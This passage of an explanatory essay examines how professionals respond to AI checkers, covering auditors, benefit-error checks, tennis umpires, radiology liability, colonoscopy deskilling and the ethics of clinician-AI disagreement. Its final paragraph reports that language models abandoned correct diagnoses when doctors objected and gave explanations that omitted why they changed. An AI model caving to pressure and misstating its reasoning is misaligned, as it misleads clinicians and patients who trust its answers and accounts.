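Some audit software produces its own estimate of a figure, which can contradict the company's. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was greatest when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

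An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports on answers from 170 Big Four auditors with about four years' experience on average. Each judged how much an imaginary bank should set aside for bad loans. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but half read that it came from human specialists and half that it came from an AI system. Depending on the version, the bank had valued the property behind its loans either by a structured method using market data or by relying more on its loan officers' judgement.

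| Bank's method | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method was structured, auditors proposed 71% of the possible correction if the evidence came from a human and 40% if it came from the AI. The structured method could also be biased, because management chose the market data. The bank had consulted only the two most favourable of three property-price indices.

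The auditors seemed to think their firm trusted the AI. On a seven-point scale, they agreed almost equally that the firm considered the AI (5.6) and the specialists (5.9) credible. They also rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whichever source contradicted it. But that higher rating reduced the correction more when the opposing evidence came from an AI.

The finding that the bank's method made a difference is less secure. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who misremembered the source or the bank's method, and the interaction between source and method was no longer statistically significant when they included those auditors. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it regularly may react differently. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that in a newer study by Commerford and Ulla, how a firm described an AI's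 ability to adapt affected how much people relied on it.

### Misses that may never surface

A missed misstatement may never be discovered, whereas most missed tumours eventually cause symptoms. People who commit fraud try to hide it, and an honest mistake can stay in old accounts indefinitely. If auditors investigate only the flagged entries, verification bias makes the software look better than it is.

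The main public sign that an audit missed an error is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Restatements can come years later, and only if someone finds the error and the company acknowledges it. A fall in restatements can therefore mean that there are fewer errors or that people are finding fewer of them.

Inspections cover only part of the work and assess how auditors did it. The British accountancy body ICAEW visited 401 firms and reviewed work on 790 audits for its 2025 monitoring report, according to ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results*. An inspector can find that an audit was done poorly even though the accounts were correct, or that it was done well even though it missed a clever fraud.

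Reviewers may also underrate audits that use analytics. The Journal of Accountancy describes two experiments in which experienced reviewers rated an audit that used analytics lower than a traditional one, even though both gave the same assurance. The first experiment suggested that reviewers treated visible effort as a sign of quality. A firm that replaced hours of sampling with a better automated test could therefore get a worse inspection result.

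### AI staff and restatements

There is no direct count of misses, so the best large-scale evidence links restatements to audit firms' hiring of AI specialists. Researchers used more than 310,000 employee profiles to measure the share of AI specialists at 36 large American audit firms. They compared three-year growth in that share with the percentage of clients that later restated their accounts for 2010 to 2017.

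Firms whose AI share grew faster had fewer restatements. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of any restatement and a 1.4% lower likelihood of a material one. Judging by the statistical model used, these appear to be percentage points. If so, the first figure is a reduction of more than a third, since about 14% of clients' annual accounts were later restated.

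That effect is surprisingly large for so little hiring. One standard deviation was 0.07% of the workforce, or 35 people in a firm of 50,000. So few specialists seem unlikely to prevent a third of restatements by themselves. Firms that hired them may also have improved their training, supervision or choice of clients.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The result barely changed when they accounted for growth in software engineers and data analysts, and clients' own hiring of AI staff made almost no difference. But they did not adjust for lasting differences between audit firms, apart from whether a firm belonged to the Big Four. All of a firm's clients also had the same AI share in a given year, but the researchers calculated the margins of error as if client companies were independent of one another, so those margins may understate the uncertainty.

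Hiring is also an indirect measure of checking. Partners told the researchers that a firm might offer 30 to 40 AI tools and expect each partner to use them on at least two or three clients. The data do not show which audits used a tool, what it flagged or what it missed, and they predate today's language models.

Restatements are hard to interpret because better checking may increase their number. In more recent data on American public companies, from 2010 to 2022, companies that adopted AI in their products went on to have more restatements but no more material misstatements. One explanation is that auditors examined these companies more closely and found more errors.

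### What regulators found and require

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, asked the six largest firms in 2024 how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, often to manage software licences.

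All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with the expected output. Such a test can confirm that a rule finds the entries it describes, but it cannot measure how many misstatements fit no rule. Only two firms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations on their approval forms. The firms were still adapting their approval processes to AI, although some AI tools were already in use. These findings describe 2024, and practice may have improved since.

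The FRC has since published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it describes as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four sources of confidence in a tool's output: its design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. It leaves how much a firm does of each to professional judgement.

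American rules address individual flags in more detail. The PCAOB states that its amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For calendar-year companies, the first accounts affected are for 2026, and auditors will not finish most of those audits until 2027. The rules cover electronic analysis generally and do not require auditors to use it.

When a detailed test flags items, the auditor must determine whether they point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. The rules also cover unflagged items when the auditor has picked out specific items to test. The auditor must then consider whether the rest could reasonably contain a material misstatement and, if so, test for that too. This makes auditors consider misses but does not give them a miss rate.

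The PCAOB declined to say whether analyzing every transaction and finding nothing to flag is enough evidence by itself, because the answer depends on the circumstances. It tightened the rules on outside documents, such as customers' orders, that the company gives auditors electronically. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), auditors must either test whether the company has altered the information or test the controls that protect it. This makes it harder for a company to pass a matching test with doctored records.

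### Food-benefit files, where someone counts the misses

American food-assistance payments have the reference standard that company audits lack. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of cases, re-examine the files and interview the households again. The sample includes cases that no one has flagged, so the auditors can find errors that earlier checks missed.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses these records to simulate a check before payment. States have a financial reason to reduce errors because, from October 2027, those with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefit costs. The simulation compares three arrangements. In the first, a statistical model picks out risky cases, and staff search selected parts of each file. In the second, AI flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the flags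 first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search risky cases that have no flags.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone could reach that target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

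Much of that saving comes from the assumptions, since no AI system read a real file. The study assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. When the success rate of ordinary searches rose to 80%, risk scores alone cost only 2.8 times as much. Flags alone were enough in 14 jurisdictions if AI could find only a narrow range of errors, and in all 27 if it could also find applicants' unreported income.

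The simulation always assumes that 80% of flags are right, but its test of slower reviews gives a rough idea of the effect of lower precision. Doubling the time per flag costs about as much as halving precision to 40%, because at 40% staff must check twice as many flags to find the same number of real errors. In that test, risk scores alone still cost 4.2 times as much as the combination. Precision of a few per cent, as in the ledger example, is far below the range the test covers.

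False flags could also hide errors in this design, because staff do not search the rest of a flagged case. If a case had a false flag and an undetected error, staff would spend five minutes checking the wrong item. For the same reason, the combined arrangement did slightly worse when staff corrected only 60% of flagged errors (24 jurisdictions reached the target) than when AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors (25 did). When staff instead worked through cases in order of risk and also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

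## How professionals behave when a machine checks them

Professionals who know that a machine will check their work may do it differently. They may become careless, and enough carelessness can cancel the checker's whole benefit. They may also take more care, or make different errors. The clearest evidence that the errors change comes from tennis.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

In 2006, tennis tournaments on hard and grass courts began to let players challenge line calls and have them reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. Officials still made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenged the call and Hawk-Eye contradicted it, a large screen showed the mistake to the whole stadium.

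Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could compare calls with and without review because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge. Their data cover 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. They worked out the officials' original calls from the ball positions, the course of each point and the challenge records, so they could also count wrong calls that nobody challenged.

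When the ball landed within 100 mm of the line, officials made the wrong call about 14% of the time without Hawk-Eye review. With review, the rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is no sign that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye might correct them.

On the closest calls, however, officials became more willing to let play continue. When the ball landed up to 20 mm out, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When it landed up to 20 mm in, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 percentage points. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the total error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

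Nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments with matches in both periods, the shift shrank by about 30% and could have been due to chance.

### Why umpires let play continue

Almog and colleagues think the officials were avoiding reversals of "out" calls, which are more unpleasant than reversals of "in" calls. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the challenger usually wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

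A wish to be overruled less often cannot explain the shift. Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so officials with that motive would have called more balls out. The shift could also reflect a concern only for the correct result. A wrong "in" call was more likely to be corrected and easier to put right, so an official with that concern would let play continue when in doubt.

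Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many close balls out. Within a match, they moved away from whichever kind of error a challenge had just exposed, as learning would predict. They moved further after a wrong "out" call, by 8.9 points per reversal, which fits the idea that this reversal is the more damaging one. However, the gap between the two kinds of error was no longer clear when the researchers compared each response with the response to a challenge that the official had won. The evidence that officials reacted to being corrected is stronger than the evidence for any one motive. An official who helped introduce the system told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to favour "in" calls.

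This change in behaviour affects how valuable review is. Officials made 13.9 errors per 100 balls near the line without review and 12.5 with it, and challenges then corrected about 3.4 of those. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the officials' response makes review about 32% more valuable than it would be if they behaved as before. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, their response makes review less valuable.

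A radiologist has better grounds to dispute a flag than an umpire has to dispute a replay, because Hawk-Eye is almost always right, while most flags in breast screening are false alarms. Medicine also has a serious equivalent of an overturned call, which is missing a disease that the software had marked.

### What jurors think of a dismissed flag

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how American jurors might treat such a miss, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they recruited two samples, of 652 and 682 people. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and judged whether the radiologist was liable. The versions of each story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants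 learned the AI's error rate.

AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a company's blog post, gives the main percentages:

| | AI had flagged the abnormality | AI had also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed: held the radiologist liable | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer: held the radiologist liable | 78.7% | 63.5% |

Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that an AI system that had also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist no more protection than using no AI. In these stories, having used AI could hurt a radiologist who missed something, but it did not help.

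An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults had a similar result for treatment decisions. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow an AI system's advice, even when it is unusual, are probably safer from a lawsuit than many assume.

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a personal reason to accept every flag. Accepting a false flag means more tests for the patient but little legal risk for the radiologist. If the radiologist dismisses a true flag, there is a record that the software was right. Such lawsuits also don't show how often radiologists are right to dismiss a flag, because those cases never reach a court. If the senior readers in Aberdeen had accepted every flag from the AI, the recall rate there would have been about 17% instead of 5%.

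Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a warning that biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. But the experiments measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' behaviour. Neither the Aberdeen readers nor the radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial accepted every flag, though they did not face American juries.

Participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When they were told that half of its flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that when the AI had also missed the abnormality, telling participants how often it did so cut findings against the radiologist from about half to a third. A hospital that measures its checker's precision and misses therefore also has evidence that could protect its staff.

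The other measure is having the radiologist read the scan twice. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business reports that 75% of participants found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would help if the AI had missed the abnormality. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so these percentages predict verdicts poorly.

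### Slackening and loss of skill

The tennis study found no general slackening, but it covers only the first few years of review. Skills could still fade over a longer period. The most direct evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before.

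*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped using it. The study counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
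|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study has the stronger design because it followed the same doctors through every phase, but it does not rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of a finding after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so the true effect could be a small loss in both countries.

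In both studies the AI marked possible polyps on the screen while the doctor was looking for them, so it was not a second reader. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is uncertain whether changes in doctors' focus or gaze explain the lower detection after AI. If they do, a checker that reports only after the doctor has finished should do less damage, because the doctor still has to search the whole image unaided, but none of these studies tested this.

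Corrections might also teach doctors more if they come after the search, because they show what the doctor missed. When a mark appears during the search, doctors can't tell whether they would have found the polyp themselves. This could be why the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but showed no clear lasting gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. By contrast, clinicians at Penda's Kenyan clinics triggered fewer red alerts over time when the software commented on what they had written. Tennis officials' error rate on balls that landed 20 to 100 mm from the line also fell by about two percentage points. Neither result proves that the corrections improved anyone's judgement, but a loss of skill would have produced the opposite.

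### Dividing the responsibility

An organisation can also influence how people respond to a checker by telling them who is responsible for the result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed the answers of 96. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

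One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group was reminded of its responsibility specifically when a physician and the AI disagreed. The control group read nothing about responsibility. The last column shows the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

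| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which is evidence against relying on blame to keep people alert. Physicians with equal responsibility were less accurate, which could be due to chance, but they were clearly worse at judging when they were right. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7).

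Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than physicians in the other groups. The dynamic group's advantage over the equal group therefore seems to come from choosing better when to revise. The published results cannot confirm this because they do not separate revisions towards correct advice from revisions towards incorrect advice.

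The experiment also tests the effect of a reminder better than the effect of legal responsibility, because nobody faced a real patient or a lawsuit. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they warn that people may start to ignore the reminders. Each group had only 24 physicians, so such a large benefit needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

### What a professional owes to a machine that disagrees

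Philosophers disagree about what a doctor should do when an AI contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that the doctor should call in another human. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and either may persuade the other. Kempt and Nagel think this is impossible with a diagnostic AI, which neither gives reasons in the sense such an exchange requires nor responds to them. The doctor must then either adopt a diagnosis they can't explain or reject it without being able to refute it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to consulting a colleague who disagrees but dies before the two can discuss it.

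Under their "rule of disagreement", a second doctor must give an opinion whenever the AI contradicts the first. If the AI agrees, the first doctor can go ahead. Arbitration in breast screening already works much like this. Their shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledges that doctors might consult the machine first and fit their diagnosis to its answer. One remedy it suggests is a system that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

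In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement between a doctor and an AI needs justifying too. The two can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that if an unexplained AI answer calls for a second doctor when it differs from the first doctor's, it should also call for one when it matches. Every case would then need another human, and the AI would save no time.

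This is a strong objection to treating agreement as proof, but agreement can still justify less review. In the imaginary office, the professional and the checker with shared blind spots disagree on 503 files, 8 of which contain an error. They both pass roughly 9,400 files, 12 of which contain an error. An error is therefore about 12 times as likely in a file where they disagree, so it makes sense to send every disagreement to a second person and only a random sample of the agreements. The sample is still necessary because more of the remaining errors are in the files on which both agreed.

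Another position is that a doctor may override the AI but must justify doing so. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a strong version by Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a doctor should normally follow an AI system whose judgments are better than the doctor's own. Bjerring and Busch allow exceptions that the doctor can justify with practical knowledge.

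Pozzi and colleagues reply that the AI system and the doctor may be judging different evidence. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding. The system's good record on similar patients does not show that its recommendation correctly accounts for this patient's condition and wishes. Requiring professionals to justify only overrides would also add to the pressure to accept every flag. It would be fairer to have them record a short reason whether they accept or dismiss a flag.

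A third view is that the AI is not a peer and its output is one more piece of evidence, like a laboratory result, so the doctor has no special duty to respond to it. Kempt and Nagel reply that a second opinion is supposed to test the first diagnosis, and that it can't do this if the doctor being tested decides how much it counts. Their reply is stronger when a radiologist can privately dismiss a flag, because the radiologist is then in effect judging their own work. An independent arbiter can treat the flag as evidence without that conflict.

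Pozzi and colleagues reject any single protocol. In the blood-clot case, waiting for another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might suggest yet another option. They think the disagreement itself can be useful, for instance if it leads the first doctor to consider a shorter course of blood thinners. That is good advice for one complicated patient, but a screening service with thousands of disagreements a year needs a standard procedure, and the rule of disagreement is a reasonable default where there is time to follow it.

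Kempt and Nagel wrote in 2021 about systems that could not discuss a diagnosis. A current language model can explain its answer and respond to objections, which looks like the exchange of reasons they thought impossible. But in the experiments on deference, several models abandoned correct answers when a doctor objected, and their explanations often left out what had changed their answer. A doctor learns little about who was right when such a model comes to agree, so the case for asking another person still stands.
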